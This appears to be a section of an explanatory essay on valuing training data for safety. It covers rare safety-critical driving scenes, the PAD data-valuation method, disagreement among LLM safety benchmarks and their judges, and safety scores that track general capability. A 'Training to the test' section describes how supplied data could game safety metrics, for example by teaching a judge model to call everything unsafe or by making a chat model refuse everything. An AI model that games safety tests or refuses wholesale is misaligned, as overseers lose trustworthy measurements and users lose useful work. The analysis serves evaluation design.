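Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* why the rarity of safety-critical scenes makes learning difficult. A model learns from the average gradient over a sample of scenes. Suppose only a share ρ of scenes are critical for safety, and the gradients from the rest average to zero. The ordinary scenes then add noise but no information about safety. If gradients are about equally variable in both kinds of scene, including the ordinary ones makes the variance of the estimate at least 1/ρ times as large. When one scene in a million is critical, the developer needs about a million times as many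 samples for the same precision.

Data valuation has the same problem when almost all the scenes in a test are uneventful. Testing only on critical scenes would help, but the developer has to decide which scenes are critical. Liu and Feng argue that the model has to learn from near misses as well as crashes. A buyer that paid only for recordings of crashes would miss some of the data it needed.

In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) propose scoring each scene directly with a weighted sum of its physical risk, the model's uncertainty about it, and how much it differs from existing training data. They stress that a rare scene isn't necessarily valuable. The score would credit dangerous and unusual scenes before training, but it doesn't measure whether training on them helps.

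### Driving demonstrations valued by their effect

PAD, short for Policy-Aware Data Valuation, tries to measure that effect. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, used it to choose from 208,413 synthetic driving demonstrations. They first train a planner, the model that decides where the car should go, on real data alone. They then run it on a separate set of real scenes and give it a score for each. The score combines penalties for crashes and breaking rules with measures such as progress and comfort. The value of demonstration i is

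value(i) = Σ over scenes j of A(j) × g(i, j)

Here g(i, j) is an influence estimate of how much demonstration i would help the planner imitate the recorded driving in scene j. A(j) is the planner's score on that scene compared with its average, so it is positive where the planner already drives well and negative where it drives badly.

This weighting can penalise demonstrations that would correct a failure, which is odd for a method meant to improve safety. Suppose A(j) is +1 for an easy scene and −1 for one in which the planner crashes. A demonstration that helps only in the easy scene, by 0.1, gets a value of +0.1, while one that helps by the same amount only in the crash scene gets −0.1. Xu and colleagues aim to favour training that resembles what already works. FedMS did the reverse when it gave more weight to classes the model got wrong.

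Even so, the values predicted overall performance fairly well. Xu and colleagues sorted the demonstrations into five equal groups by value and retrained without each group in turn. Removing either of the two lowest-valued groups raised the driving score, by 0.70 and 1.41 points, while removing the highest-valued group lowered it by 1.30. The rank correlation between a group's value and the effect of removing it was −0.90. The reported p-value of 0.037 overstates the strength of this evidence, because an exact calculation for five groups gives about 0.08.

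They then added only the highest-valued quarter of the demonstrations to the real data. The table gives the results for one planner, DiffusionDrive, on the standard test.

| Training data | Overall score | Avoiding collisions | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 84.8 | 98.2 | 87.6 | 88.0 |
| Real + all synthetic | 85.5 | 98.1 | 96.5 | 76.5 |
| Real + random quarter | 85.7 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 79.0 |
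| Real + PAD's quarter | 88.3 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 87.9 |

PAD clearly helped. On a harder test, it raised the overall score from 27.9 with real data to 32.9, while a random quarter scored 29.2. But the collision score hardly changed on the standard test. Most of the gain over real data came from progress, and much of the gain over a random quarter came from comfort. A buyer who wanted fewer crashes would need to separately value the demonstrations for their effect on crashes.

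Some severe failures also did not show in the average scores. Xu and colleagues counted the scenes in which a retrained planner scored more than 50 points below the one trained on all the data. They found 411 when they removed the highest-valued group, and between 310 and 418 when they removed one of the two lowest-valued groups. Any retraining will lower the scores in some scenes, so removing the data may not have caused all of these failures. Still, demonstrations that lowered the average may have prevented serious failures in particular scenes.

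The values were also specific to each planner, much as influence scores differed between language models. Across three planners, the rank correlations between values for the same demonstrations were only 0.03 to 0.11. Of the demonstrations in the top quarter for at least one of two planners, about 15% were in the top quarter for both, compared with 14% expected by chance.

### Safety tests that disagree

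Any measure that gives separate credit for safety needs a safety score, and the choice of score can matter a lot. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the prompts in five safety benchmarks from the methods used to judge the answers. They had 13 open models answer all the prompts once, then applied every judging method to the same answers. The table shows the results for prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

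| Judging method | What counts as unsafe | Answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises ethical concerns | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial compliance against policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

If the release condition allowed up to 20% unsafe answers, the average model would pass under JailbreakBench's method and fail under the other four. The choice of method also limits how much credit refusal data can receive, because such data could reduce unsafe answers by at most 12 percentage points under JailbreakBench's method but by up to 45 under StrongREJECT's.

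For eight of the 13 models, changing the judging method moved the score more than changing the prompts did. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks throughout, while one model fine-tuned for finance moved by nine places. Datasets with a very large effect on safety might likewise score well on most tests, while results for other datasets might vary more. Agreement was also better for fraud and adult content than for privacy, hate or political campaigning.

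A dataset's measured effect on safety can be positive on one benchmark and negative on another. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the GSM8K maths problems. After fine-tuning, the model gave fewer harmful answers to the safety prompts in SORRY-Bench but more to those in BeaverTails-Intent, with the same classifier judging both. A developer could therefore report that the maths data made the model safer or less safe, depending on which prompts they used.

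### Safety or general ability?

A safety score can also change because a model's general ability has changed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. The model began to answer safety prompts with single letters too, and the classifier judged many of these meaningless replies harmful. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%. The science questions would get a large negative safety value, probably because they taught the model to reply with a letter.

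*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar problem in small models. Answers that a judge labelled neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe were often just poorly written. Two judges agreed on 75% of answers in one benchmark and 81% in another, and their disagreements were enough to change the ranking of models considerably.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge on MMLU, while the share of safe records correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16. A dataset that improved general knowledge might therefore earn safety credit under the first measure but very little under the second.

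That credit may be deserved, since a model that understands a situation better may be safer. But a buyer who values capability and safety separately could pay for the same improvement twice. One way to avoid this is to compare the dataset with an ordinary one that raises MMLU by the same amount, and give safety credit only for the difference in safety.

An agent can also score well on safety because it lacks capability. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to help but can't use its tools gets a good safety score. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, at 0.89, but it correctly identified only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge and did badly on a test of prompt injection. If AgentHarm were the only safety measure, a supplier whose data made an agent worse at using tools could receive a high safety value.

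### Training to the test

Suppliers who know how a buyer measures safety can produce data designed to raise that score. R-Judge's main score is F1, and because 52.7% of its records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57. A dataset that taught any of those five to call everything unsafe would raise its score by at least 0.12 while making its judgements useless. Balanced accuracy would avoid this problem, because a model that always answers "unsafe" would score only 0.5.

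For a chat model, the equivalent is to refuse everything. Separate values would show the damage to ordinary performance, and a release condition would give such a model a utility near zero. Data that is useful but fits the test too closely is harder to detect. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the replies to address the same five kinds of risk that the patient safety test covers, such as overconfident diagnosis. The models may have become safer in general, but the test can't show whether they improved on other risks.

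A buyer could keep its test prompts secret and replace them regularly. It could also include kinds of attack that suppliers have never seen, as the ReSI experiments did with X-Teaming. But secrecy makes it harder for suppliers to check their payments, so they might want an independent evaluator to run the test.

### Harms that nobody has tested for

None of these methods can give credit for preventing a harm that the tests don't cover. The 500 examples of an unusual attack described earlier would have had a value of zero in January even if the developer had added a safety column, a threshold or a measure of the worst cases.

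A developer can partly prepare for new kinds of harm by leaving known kinds out of the training data, as in the test of refusal examples suggested earlier. Data that still helps with several of the omitted kinds is more likely to help with a new one. But this method gives no credit to examples that protect against only one new attack, and those may be the most useful if that attack appears.

The buyer could instead estimate what such examples are worth. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that attackers will start using the method this year, and having the data ready would then save $1 million, the examples are worth about $100,000 today, or $10,000 if the chance is 1%. The buyer has to get that probability from people who study attackers, because the model's test scores contain no information about it.
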